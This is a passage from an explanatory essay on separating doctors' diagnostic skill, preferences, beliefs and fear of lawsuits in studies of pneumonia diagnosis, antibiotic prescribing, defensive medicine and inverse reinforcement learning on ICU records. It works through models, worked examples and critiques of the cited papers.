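### A noisy reading and a threshold

Earlier studies usually let either skill or preference vary among doctors, but not both. According to Chan and colleagues, Abaluck and colleagues assumed in their study of lung clots that doctors rank patients equally well but set different thresholds, while Currie and Macleod (2017), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, assumed that doctors have the same preferences but differ in skill. Chan and colleagues estimate both skill and preference for each radiologist.

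In their model, each patient has an underlying severity ν, and has pneumonia if ν exceeds a cutoff ν̄. The radiologist does not see ν, only an image that gives an impression w of it. Both quantities follow a standard bell curve, and the correlation between them, α, measures the radiologist's diagnostic skill. At α = 1 the radiologist sees the severity perfectly, while at α = 0 the image tells the radiologist nothing. A needless diagnosis costs 1, a missed pneumonia costs β, and the radiologist diagnoses whenever w exceeds a threshold τ. The best threshold is

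τ* = [ν̄ − √(1 − α²) · Φ⁻¹(β / (1 + β))] / α

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The formula has a simple meaning, which is that the radiologist should diagnose whenever the chance of pneumonia, given the image, is above 1 / (1 + β).

Chan and colleagues estimate an average β of 6.71, so the average radiologist treats one missed pneumonia as about as bad as seven needless diagnoses, and diagnoses pneumonia when its probability is at least 13%. The 10th percentile of β among radiologists is 5.60 and the 90th is 7.91. Skill averages 0.85, with a 10th percentile of 0.76 and a 90th of 0.93.

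Two hypothetical radiologists both have the average β of 6.71, but one has a skill of 0.93 and the other 0.76. Each reads X-rays for 1,000 patients, of whom 51 have pneumonia, in line with Chan and colleagues' estimate. The model gives the first two rows of this table. The last row shows the result if a manager makes the less skilled radiologist diagnose pneumonia as rarely as the more skilled one. The loss is the number of needless diagnoses plus 6.71 for each miss.

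| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Needless diagnoses | Missed pneumonias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.93 | 95 | 49 | 5.3 | 85 |
| Skill 0.76 | 118 | 82 | 15.4 | 185 |
| Skill 0.76, held to 95 diagnoses | 95 | 62 | 18.7 | 188 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients, yet misses about three times as many cases of pneumonia as the more skilled one. Both have the same preferences and diagnose once the chance of pneumonia reaches 13%, but they differ in how suspicious an image has to look to reach that threshold. If a skilled radiologist sees only faint signs, the patient is probably healthy. A less skilled radiologist who sees the same signs is more likely to have failed to recognize a pneumonia, so it makes sense for them to diagnose.

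This does not hold at every level of skill. A radiologist who learned nothing from the image would give every patient a 5.1% chance of pneumonia, which is below 13%, and so would diagnose no one.

An analyst who assumed that both radiologists had a skill of 0.93 would need a different goal to explain the 118 diagnoses. The formula would then give a missed case a weight of 12.5, nearly twice the true weight. The analyst could correct this error by counting missed cases, but not by collecting more X-rays and looking only at diagnoses. There were 15.4 misses, whereas a radiologist with a skill of 0.93 who diagnosed 118 patients would miss fewer than 5.3.

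The last row of the table shows why uniform guidelines can backfire. Holding the less skilled radiologist to 95 diagnoses avoids 20 needless ones but adds about three missed pneumonias, which is slightly worse by the standard both radiologists share. Raising that radiologist's skill to 0.93 would cut the harm from both kinds of error by more than half.

Chan and colleagues simulated such changes for the full range of radiologists. Imposing the best single threshold on all radiologists made results worse overall, and tailoring the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped only a little. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and combine their impressions achieved 35% of the improvement that perfect diagnosis would bring. The researchers consider the 35% an upper bound, since colleagues at the same hospital may make the same mistakes.

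They also simulated what would happen if radiologists differed in only one respect. Giving everyone average skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the average preference reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. Preferences therefore affect how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, but it would be badly wrong to attribute all of the variation to them.

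### What the estimated preferences depend on

The finding that skill differs is more secure than the estimates of preference. It depends mainly on patients being assigned close to randomly and misses being counted fairly. If radiologists with high diagnosis rates received sicker patients, both diagnoses and misses would rise without any difference in skill. The comparisons of patient characteristics make such a difference in patients unlikely.

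The count of misses is imperfect because some patients go to other hospitals and some develop pneumonia only after the X-ray. The results barely changed when Chan and colleagues included only patients who relied heavily on the veterans' system, or counted only misses that led to a hospital admission. Their model also allows for pneumonia that was not yet visible.

To estimate β, Chan and colleagues need to know how each radiologist could have traded misses against needless diagnoses. The data show only the combination each radiologist chose. The assumption that severity and impressions follow bell curves supplies all the other combinations, so it also determines the preference inferred from that choice. If the true tradeoff has another shape, the estimated preferences are wrong, though radiologists would still differ in skill. Chan and colleagues suggest that richer data could help, for example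 if the cost of a diagnosis changed while a radiologist's skill stayed the same.

The number of needless diagnoses also depends on how common pneumonia is, which the data do not show directly. Without assuming the bell curves, Chan and colleagues could say only that between 1.5% and 7.3% of patients had pneumonia.

The model also assumes that radiologists know their own skill. Suppose the radiologist with a skill of 0.76 believes it is 0.93 and gives a missed case the usual weight of 6.71. They will use the skilled colleague's threshold and diagnose 95 patients. An analyst who measures the radiologist's skill correctly, but assumes the radiologist knows it too, will infer a weight of 5.1, which is below the 10th percentile of the estimated weights. Overconfidence will therefore look like less concern about missed pneumonia, and misjudged skill could account for much of the spread in what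 the study calls preferences. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists' false beliefs about their own skill would have the same effect as different preferences.

Researchers can measure such beliefs. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) uses radiologists' assessments to calculate each radiologist's accuracy and how far their average confidence departs from it. Similar data on the veterans' radiologists would show which of them misjudged their own skill, and so which of the low weights reflect overconfidence.

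The study's measure of skill may not reflect pure ability either. The more skilled radiologists were older, read a larger share of chest X-rays, and wrote shorter reports but spent more time on them. Chan and colleagues infer that effort may be part of skill. If some radiologists hurry because they care less about the patient, their mistakes will be counted as low skill, although the cause is partly a difference in goals. The measure also includes how clearly a radiologist communicates with the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

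### Prescribing before the test result arrives

Chan and colleagues could not reliably count needless pneumonia diagnoses. This problem does not arise with urinary tract infections, because a laboratory test can establish whether a patient had a bacterial infection regardless of what the doctor decided. The result takes about three days, but many patients are in pain and an infection can become serious, so the doctor has to decide at the first visit whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Antibiotics work only against bacteria, and each use contributes to *antibiotic resistance*, in which bacteria evolve to survive the drugs. A needless prescription therefore harms other people without helping the patient.

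Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, studied 36,972 such first visits to 175 Danish primary care clinics in 2011 and 2012. Most Danish clinics have a single doctor, and doctors earn nothing from prescribing. They prescribed an antibiotic at 39% of visits, and 38% of patients turned out to have a bacterial infection. Although these rates are close, doctors prescribed to only 60% of patients with an infection and to 26% of those without one.

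The model builds on Chan and colleagues' approach. Let y be 1 if the patient has an infection and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if the doctor prescribes and 0 otherwise. The doctor's reward is

π = −y(1 − d) − βd

The doctor's payoff falls by 1 when an infection goes untreated until the result arrives, and by β with every prescription, where β is the weight the doctor puts on resistance. The doctor prescribes when the chance of infection exceeds β, so a higher β means fewer treatments, which is the opposite of how Chan and colleagues' β works.

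Ribers and Ullrich split diagnostic skill into what doctors learn from a patient's records, such as age and previous infections, and what they learn from the examination, which includes the patient's account of the symptoms and a quick urine test. To measure how much the records reveal, they trained an algorithm on 2010 visits to predict infections. Doctors who relied only on records would prescribe more often as the predicted risk rose, but would treat infected and uninfected patients with the same records alike. If they relied only on the examination, they would prescribe more often to infected patients, whatever the predicted risk. Ribers and Ullrich infer how much doctors at each clinic use each source from the mixture of these two patterns in their prescribing.

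Most clinics relied more on the examination than on the records, and about a fifth seemed to use almost none of the information in them. Clinics with older doctors tended to learn less from the examination, and clinics that used the quick urine test more often tended to learn more.

The average β was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across clinics. The average doctor therefore prescribes when the chance of infection exceeds 43%, and considers leaving one infection untreated for three days about as bad as 2.3 needless prescriptions. Clinics one standard deviation below and above the average would have thresholds of 33% and 53%. These differences remain after the model accounts for skill, so doctors seem to weigh resistance differently.

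### When doctors and society weigh resistance differently

Suppose that 0.43 is exactly right for a certain doctor, and that society would put the weight at 0.55. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, the doctor will prescribe, because 0.50 is more than 0.43, but society would prefer to wait for the laboratory result. Even though the doctor has judged the patient's risk correctly and the analyst has measured the doctor's preference correctly, a program that learned its reward from this doctor would prescribe too many antibiotics by society's standard.

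Ribers and Ullrich simulated four interventions to see how much this matters. In the first, an algorithm uses the records and the doctor's decision to decide who receives an antibiotic immediately. In the other three, doctors keep the final decision but receive the algorithm's prediction from the records, an incentive to prescribe less, or both. The incentive, which could be a tax on antibiotics or a reminder about resistance, raises each doctor's β slightly.

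| Intervention | All prescriptions | Infections treated at once | Needless prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides | −8.9% | no change | −22.7% |
| Predictions for doctors | +3.5% | +8.3% | −3.9% |
| Predictions and an incentive | −8.1% | no change | −20.6% |
| Incentive only | −8.1% | −5.7% | −11.8% |

If the algorithm decides, needless prescriptions drop by more than a fifth with no loss in treated infections. Much of this reduction comes from replacing the doctors' weights with one that the designers chose, rather than from better prediction. When the doctors receive the predictions but keep their own weights, they prescribe slightly more antibiotics overall.

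Better information alone might not reduce prescribing, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to 39% of patients and 38% have an infection. Even a perfect instant test would only shift the antibiotics to infected patients, leaving the total about the same.

An incentive alone reduces the total number of prescriptions but leaves more infections untreated, because doctors who cannot tell which patients are infected also cut needed prescriptions. Combining the incentive with a prediction works better because the prediction helps doctors choose which prescriptions to give up.

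The best intervention depends on society's own β. If it is below about 0.43, society does best by giving doctors predictions and letting them decide. Above that, it does better with the algorithm or with predictions and an incentive. The incentive alone is never best. We cannot determine what society's β should be from the doctors' decisions, and Ribers and Ullrich note that there are no reliable estimates of the cost of resistance.

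Many clinics would also be worse off, by their own estimated weights, if the algorithm made the decisions. Every clinic would gain from receiving the predictions and deciding for itself. A hospital or government that imposes a different weight should therefore expect some resistance from doctors, even if the predictions are excellent.

### How firm is the 0.43?

Ribers and Ullrich point out that the estimated β combines how harmful the doctor believes resistance to be with how much the doctor cares about that harm. As with the doctor who tested at 2%, the data cannot separate the belief from the value, because laboratory results show only who had an infection. Anything else that affects prescribing, such as a patient who insists on an antibiotic, will also affect the estimate.

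Ribers and Ullrich could not rely on random assignment, as in the X-ray study, because Danish patients usually see a doctor near their home. They instead use the predicted risks to adjust for differences between clinics' patients. This requires the algorithm to rank patients correctly and doctors to know both their own skill and the mix of patients they see. If one clinic's patients are harder to diagnose in ways that the records do not capture, the model will underestimate its doctors' skill.

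The study also includes only visits where the doctor sent a urine sample to the laboratory. Doctors usually do this when the quick test is inconclusive, so the estimates may not apply to clearer cases. After accounting for predicted risk, Ribers and Ullrich found little sign that clinics differed in whom they chose to test, but that does not show how doctors weigh resistance when they see no need for a laboratory test.

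The estimates also changed considerably between versions of the study. An earlier version with the same title (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020) estimated an average β of 0.56 and found that giving doctors predictions would reduce prescribing by 25.4%. The later version found that it would increase prescribing by 3.5%. Both versions use Danish laboratory data, but the earlier one required the algorithm's predictions to be unbiased, while the later one requires only that they rank patients correctly. This difference may or may not explain why the estimated effect on prescribing reversed. The finding that doctors differ in both skill and preference appears in both versions and looks more dependable than any particular value of β.

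The simulations assume that doctors use the predictions perfectly, but a recent experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to judge written cases of suspected urinary infection before and after seeing a test result. They told some doctors that the result came from an AI tool and others that it came from the familiar quick urine test. Both had the same stated accuracy, detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of uninfected patients. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 67% and a negative one lower it to 25%.

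Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool, and about a third of them practically ignored it. They gave too little weight to its negative results in particular, and so prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative urine test. In a real clinic, predictions might therefore prevent fewer needless prescriptions than in the simulations.

This also creates a problem for anyone who infers preferences after such a tool is introduced. Suppose a negative result lowers a patient's chance of infection from 50% to 25%, but a doctor with a β of 0.43 ignores it and prescribes. An analyst who assumes that the doctor used the result will conclude that β is below 0.25 and that the doctor hardly worries about resistance.

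## Defensive medicine: separating fear of lawsuits from care for patients

A doctor who judges every risk correctly may still weigh their own interests along with the patient's. *Defensive medicine* means tests, treatments or refusals of care that a doctor chooses to lower the risk of a lawsuit rather than to benefit the patient.

Fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to provide more care or less. A doctor who worries about being sued over a missed heart attack may order a test that isn't worthwhile for the patient. Researchers call this positive defensive medicine. In negative defensive medicine, or avoidance, the doctor declines to treat a risky patient or perform a risky procedure because a bad result could lead to a lawsuit.

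An analyst who sees only treatments would read the extra tests as concern for the patient, as with the doctor who tests at a 2% risk. Avoiding risky procedures would also look like a clinical value. Suppose an operation would save 30 of every 100 patients with some condition but kill 10 others. A surgeon who thinks a death in surgery is as bad as a death from the disease may still refuse to operate, because they expect families to sue only over deaths in surgery. To the analyst, the surgeon would appear to think a death in surgery is more than three times as bad as a death from the disease.

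### What doctors report

Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including emergency medicine and neurosurgery. Nine in ten said they practiced defensive medicine, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). AuntMinnie's *JAMA study defensive medicine fuels unneeded imaging exams* (2005) reports that 824 of the 1,333 doctors in the sample replied, and that when asked about their most recent defensive act, they most often described an unneeded scan or X-ray.

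These answers show that doctors feel some pressure, but not how much of their care results from it. A doctor who orders one defensive scan a year and a doctor who orders five a day can both answer yes. The doctors angriest about lawsuits may have been the most likely to reply. Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* describes the period as volatile for malpractice insurance, so many doctors probably wanted legal reform.

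Doctors may also be wrong about their own motives. They may blame a needless scan on fear of lawsuits because that is a more comfortable explanation than habit or uncertainty about the diagnosis. Conversely, a doctor who has ordered defensive scans for twenty years may have come to think of them as good care.

Some researchers have matched doctors' survey answers to their patients' records. *Fear of lawsuits linked to MDs' decisions* describes a survey of more than 3,500 doctors who treated Medicare patients with chest pain, headache or lower back pain. Doctors who were very concerned about malpractice ordered certain tests more often. *Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* attributes 8% to 20% of costs to defensive medicine, depending on the assumed reduction in fear. But doctors who worry more about lawsuits may also worry more about their patients, in which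 case the correlation would overstate the effect of liability.

### Patients who cannot sue

Comparing similar patients, only some of whom can sue, would be more informative. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) makes this comparison in the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients cannot sue over care from military doctors in military hospitals, but everyone else in the system can.

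| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital would not be enough, because military hospitals may treat everyone less intensively. For example, many of their doctors earn a salary and are paid no more for an extra procedure. Comparing the two groups of patients within military hospitals would not be enough either, because active-duty patients tend to be healthier.

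Frakes and Gruber therefore compared the differences, in one analysis using the resources spent on each hospital stay by service members and families of all ages. Care was about 5% less intensive in military hospitals than in civilian ones for family members, and about 9% less intensive for active-duty patients. If the setting accounts for 5% in both groups, the inability to sue accounts for the remaining 4% or so among active-duty patients. That remainder was about 5% when they also adjusted for which doctor treated the patient, so it does not simply reflect different doctors.

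*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the overall reduction in inpatient spending at 5%, based on records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, reports that the effect was stronger in states that did not limit damages for pain and suffering. That is what one would expect if fear of lawsuits were the cause, since civilian doctors in those states had more to fear from a lawsuit.

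The 5% effect is modest beside the nine in ten doctors who report practicing defensive medicine. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers concluded that doctors treat patients less intensively when those patients can't sue, and that the effect on US health spending is limited. The 5% may understate the effect of doctors' fear of lawsuits, because habits formed with patients who can sue may also shape how doctors treat those who can't.

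The bar on lawsuits remains largely in place. Service members can now file malpractice claims with the military itself, but the military approved only 20 of 597 claims from 2020 to 2024, according to *The Feres Doctrine* by Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group critical of the bar.

### What hospital closures add

Because patients have some choice of hospital, active-duty patients with complicated problems might tend to choose civilian hospitals and receive more care there for medical reasons. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed patients toward civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Active-duty patients gained the right to sue if they moved to a civilian hospital, whereas family members could sue both before and after a closure.

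When a military hospital closed, patients who had lived within 40 miles of it used military hospitals 23% less. Care for active-duty patients then became 3% to 4% more intensive relative to care for other patients.

That increase is surprisingly large, because the 23% reduction corresponds to only about 13 in every 100 active-duty patients. If those patients alone produced the increase, their care must have become at least 20% more intensive, far more than the main estimate of 5%. Something besides the right to sue may have changed, such as which active-duty patients were hospitalized. Frakes and Gruber's main estimates also use differences in patients' distance from a military hospital, and they describe their evidence as suggestive.

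They also checked conditions that patients can't easily postpone, which they identified by how often admissions fell on a weekend. Patients with these conditions have less time to choose a hospital, but their care was still about 3% less intensive when they could not sue. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to patients' choices.

### Whether the extra care helped

Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that patients who could not sue had more deaths or readmissions. NBER's summary calls this result "not dispositive". Only 0.47% of patients in the full sample died within 90 days, so the study could easily miss a 10% increase in deaths, which would mean about one extra death for every 2,100 patients.

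The difference in treatment is better evidence about motives than the lack of a difference in outcomes. A doctor who thought a test was worth ordering for the patient's sake would order it whether or not the patient could sue. If the doctor orders it only for patients who can sue, the patient's welfare is probably not the whole reason, even if the test helps.

### When states change the law

An earlier study, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996), examined elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State reforms that directly reduced malpractice liability, such as limits on damages, lowered spending by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

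NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* also reports that the effect was larger for the less severe form of heart disease, where doctors probably had more discretion over treatment. The extra care due to liability cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

Later results are more mixed. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that limits on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce spending and the use of care without worsening outcomes. But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, which is odd because needless testing is the standard example of defensive medicine.

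Several studies found that malpractice reforms had little or no effect. Sloan and Shadle (2009) detected no effect on Medicare payments for heart attacks, breast cancer, stroke or diabetes. Waxman and colleagues (2014) studied emergency care in three states that made negligence harder to prove. Charges per visit fell in Georgia but not in South Carolina or Texas, and the reforms had no detectable effect on the use of diagnostic tests. Moghtaderi and colleagues (2019) even found that limits on damages increased spending on imaging among Medicare patients.

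One possible reason is that these reforms change less than immunity does. A limit on damages reduces what a patient can win, but insurance usually pays the damages anyway, and the doctor may still face months of stress and a damaged reputation. This explanation fits the Waxman study less well, since a negligence standard that is harder for patients to meet should discourage many suits. The doctors in that study may not have trusted the new law to protect them, or may have kept testing out of habit.

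Reforms may also have opposite effects that cancel out. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* points out that doctors with less to fear may stop avoiding risky patients and may provide more services that are profitable but risky. If a reform leads a hospital to order fewer needless scans but perform a larger number of difficult operations, the hospital's spending may not change even though liability influenced both decisions. Childbirth seems to be a case where care rises when liability falls. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that a later study of the military health system by Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed more cesarean sections when patients could not sue.

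Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect because it is too imprecise to detect one. The null results therefore don't show that doctors ignore lawsuits, but they are a reason not to apply the military system's 22% to hospitals elsewhere.

Evidence from outside the United States also shows that fear of lawsuits affects some kinds of care more than others. *Increased Perception of Malpractice Liability and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* examines court rulings in Taiwan that made doctors feel more exposed to lawsuits. The obstetricians most at risk ordered more laboratory tests but did not change how often they performed cesareans.

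### The 2% doctor with and without liability

The military system comes close to the experiment needed for the doctor who tests at a 2% risk of disease. If that doctor perceives risk correctly, the weight of 49 on a missed case has two parts:

weight = m + q · c

where m is the harm to the patient, q is the chance the doctor sees of a missed case leading to a suit, and c is how bad a suit would be for the doctor. Removing liability makes q zero. If half of the 49 was fear of a lawsuit, only m = 24.5 remains and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 24.5), or about 3.9%.

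A doctor may also both fear lawsuits and double the odds of disease, so there are four cases to distinguish:

| Doctor | Threshold with liability | Without liability | Without liability and with accurate risk figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, no fear of suits | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Doubles the odds, no fear of suits | 2% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Accurate beliefs, half fear of suits | 2% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
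| Doubles the odds, half fear of suits | 2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |

Removing liability shows what share of the doctor's concern is for the patient, even if the doctor exaggerates risk, because the odds at the threshold double whenever half the weight disappears. But it does not show how much weight the doctor gives the patient. The last two doctors both move to 3.9%, yet the first gives a missed case a patient weight of 24.5 and the second gives it 12.25. Telling them apart would require accurate risk figures.

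The change in threshold also reveals only the product of q, the chance of a suit, and c, how bad the doctor considers a suit to be. A doctor who sees a 5% chance of a suit and considers a suit as bad as 490 needless tests changes the threshold by the same amount as one who sees a 10% chance and considers a suit as bad as 245.

To infer the new threshold from a 22% drop in testing, the analyst also needs to know patients' risks. If 22% of the patients whom doctors used to test had risks between 2% and 3.9%, the drop would be consistent with fear making up half the doctor's weight. If far fewer had risks in that range, the threshold must have risen above 3.9%.

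### Why a second environment helps

Amin and Singh (2016) study this idea in general in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They define an *environment* as everything about a decision problem except the reward, including what each action leads to. Watching the same person act optimally in a second environment rules out some of the rewards that fit their choices in the first, because the true reward has to explain both sets of choices.

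Amin and Singh prove that an analyst who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover the reward as fully as behavior ever allows. Only the reward's scale and constant offset stay unknown, and neither affects any decision. The analyst must still assume that the reward is not zero everywhere.

The liability example fits this framework if the reward includes a fixed penalty for being sued. Working in a military hospital then changes a doctor's chance of being sued but not the doctor's goals.

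*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for noisy choice. Suppose doctors at one hospital give a drug to 73% of patients in some state, and the drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. With α = 1, the noisy-choice formula implies that the doctors value giving the drug one point more than withholding it. They might value recovery at 10 points and giving the drug itself at −1 point, since 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Or they might place no value on recovery and value giving the drug itself at 1 point.

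Now suppose the same doctors work at a second hospital, where the drug raises the chance of recovery by only 10 points, and they give it to 50% of such patients. The first explanation predicts this rate, since the drug's net value is now 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, but the second predicts that they would still give it to 73%.

The same reasoning applies to problems with many states. The sepsis model has 750 states and 25 actions, so its reward contains 18,750 numbers. A policy supplies only 18,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves 750 free. Cao and colleagues show that a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the whole reward except for one constant added to every entry. Observing the same person with a different discount factor can do the same.

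These proofs assume that the reward stays the same, that the analyst knows what each action leads to in both environments, and that the person chooses optimally apart from noise of a known form. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to several experts with the same reward, but acknowledges that people do not follow this idealized model. For example, a doctor who thinks the odds are twice what they are makes the same mistake at both hospitals.

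### When beliefs or patients change too

A change in liability may affect more than the chance of a suit. Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, linked insurance claims to malpractice lawsuits in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, but patients' outcomes did not improve. Doctors in departments that the suit did not name also responded this way, more strongly if their department did similar work to the one named.

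The reaction also disappeared within ten weeks. Doctors reacted about equally whether their hospital won or lost, and far more strongly to a nonfatal assault on a colleague, so money doesn't seem to be the main reason. An alternative abstract of the same work, *Fear and Risk Perception*, adds that the responses do not fit rational expectations. An analyst who fitted one fixed reward to the whole period would therefore average a few weeks when doctors were frightened with many ordinary weeks.

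Fear of lawsuits can be rational. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Why Do So Many Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, doctors who spent more in one year were substantially less likely to be sued in the next. This is a correlation, but it suggests some defensive care may protect the doctor.

A recent lawsuit could also make the disease seem more likely, because it reminds doctors of a case that went wrong. Suppose a doctor has no fear of lawsuits but overestimates the odds of disease by a factor of two whenever suits are in the news. If removing liability also removes these reminders, the doctor will judge risk correctly and raise the threshold from 2% to 3.9%. The analyst will see the same change as before and wrongly conclude that half of this doctor's concern was also about lawsuits.

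Differences between patients can mislead in the same way. If 10% of patients at a civilian hospital have a risk above 2%, but only 7.8% at a military hospital do, a doctor who tests everyone above 2% will order 22% fewer tests at the military hospital even if the doctor's goals are the same. Frakes and Gruber can partly correct for this by comparing active-duty patients with family members at the same hospitals. They have no similar check on beliefs, because hospital records do not show how likely the doctor thought the disease was.

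## Unexpected decisions in intensive care: mistakes or missing information

Hospital records also leave out much of what doctors see and hear at the bedside. If a doctor treats one patient differently from others whose records look the same, the doctor may have made a mistake, or may have known something that nobody wrote down. Two IRL papers on low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV start from different explanations. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi and colleagues) treats departures from the usual pattern as probable mistakes and removes those patients from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the doctors were right and calculates how much information must be missing. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both papers.

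### Removing care that departs from the consensus

Bovenzi and colleagues used the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, they sorted patients' measurements into 200 states. They allowed four treatment options for low blood pressure and five for sepsis, including antibiotics and ventilation.

They first fitted a reward to every patient's history with maximum entropy IRL. Then they scored each history by how far its treatments fell short of the ones this reward favored:

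C = [exp(r_sel(1) − r_opt(1)) × … × exp(r_sel(n) − r_opt(n))]^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps in the history. At each step, r_sel is the reward expected in the patient's next state after the treatment the doctor selected, and r_opt is the same quantity for the favored treatment. The score is the exponential of the negative average shortfall, where the shortfall at each step is r_opt minus r_sel. A doctor who always chose the favored treatment scores 1, and one who fell short by an average of 0.1 per step scores 0.90.

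The score is an average, so it detects persistent small departures better than a rare large one. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so a shortfall of 1 is a serious error. One such error lowers the score to 0.90 in a stay of 10 steps, but only to 0.98 in a stay of 50. The score also measures only one step ahead, so a treatment that makes the patient worse at first and better later lowers the doctor's score.

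Bovenzi and colleagues then dropped the lowest-scoring histories and fitted the reward again. They reasoned that a history with a few visibly poor decisions probably contains others that the model missed. In their main results they kept half the histories, and they also tried 20% and 80%. They fixed these shares in advance, so the method would discard half the histories even if every doctor had chosen perfectly.

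### What pruning changed

In the low blood pressure data, the 25 states with the highest rewards looked almost the same after pruning. The 25 with the lowest rewards looked sicker, as their average lactate rose from 4.5 to 5.3 millimoles per liter and a blood marker of liver damage doubled. Dropping half of the histories at random left both measurements nearly unchanged, so it matters which histories are removed. But that comparison used a single random draw, which also shifted the average blood pressure of the lowest-reward states by 13 mmHg.

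When the reward for a low blood pressure state changed, it often increased. In sepsis, the changes were more evenly spread, and the rewards differed a lot between the first and second fits.

Bovenzi and colleagues correctly point out that pruning changed the recommended treatments, so the two rewards cannot describe the same policy. But this doesn't tell us which reward is closer to what doctors want. Some details are discouraging. When they kept what appears to be only the most conventional fifth of the histories, the average heart rate in the best-rewarded states rose from 77 to 103 beats per minute, and lactate and creatinine also rose. In sepsis, the best-rewarded states both before and after pruning had patients breathing almost pure oxygen, which doctors normally reserve for the very sick.

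Patients' outcomes give little support either. Low-scoring histories tended to end in states with lower rewards, but those rewards come from the same method that scored the decisions. Death in hospital is a more independent check, and Bovenzi and colleagues found no statistically significant link between deaths and the histories they dropped (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis).

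They reply, fairly, that death is only one outcome and that patients differ in how ill they are to begin with. Doctors might depart from routine mostly with patients who are less ill, in which case their mistakes would not show up as extra deaths. But if they do so mostly with sicker patients, equal death rates could mean that the unusual care was better. So the paper has no outside evidence that the dropped histories contain worse care.

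### Conflicting accounts of who would benefit

Bovenzi and colleagues also examined whether some groups of patients would gain more than others from consensus treatment, but the paper reports the findings inconsistently. According to the introduction, the gain is uniform across groups for patients with low blood pressure, but among sepsis patients it is significantly larger for Black patients than for White ones. In the results section, the gain differs between Black and White patients with low blood pressure (p = 0.026), and there are no significant differences between groups in sepsis. The discussion and the table of significance tests match the results section, so the introduction is probably wrong.

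The table and the text also give inconsistent results by insurance and language for patients with low blood pressure. In the text, the gain differs significantly by insurance (p = 0.007) but not by language, while the reverse is true in the table. The number of asterisks for language in the table matches a p-value of 0.007, so someone may have swapped the two columns.

Even if the results section is correct, the racial difference is small, at 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1, and the low blood pressure data included only 349 Black patients. The gain is in the learned reward, not in health. Bovenzi and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of unequal care, which would fit other research on health disparities. But these patients' care would also look further from the consensus if their records left out more of the information that mattered to their treatment.

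### Mistakes that most doctors share

Consensus is a reasonable standard when doctors make different mistakes. If one gives too much fluid and another starts drugs too late, but most doctors get each decision right, the usual choice in each state will be a good one and the errors will stand out.

Dropping the lowest-scoring histories fails when most doctors make the same mistake. Suppose that 80 of 100 doctors aim for a blood pressure of 75 mmHg and 20 aim for 65, which is better for patients. The first reward will favor 75, so the 20 doctors who are right will get the lowest scores. After the analyst drops half of the histories, all 50 that remain will come from doctors aiming for 75, up from 80% of the original data, so the second reward will favor the wrong target even more clearly.

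Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have no clear consensus, and that the first fit learns from the same decisions it is then used to judge. They suggest fitting the reward from several random starting points and dropping only the histories that always rank low, or dropping fewer histories in each round over more rounds. Either change might make the ranking more stable, but wouldn't help with a bias that most doctors share, because every fit would learn from the same majority.

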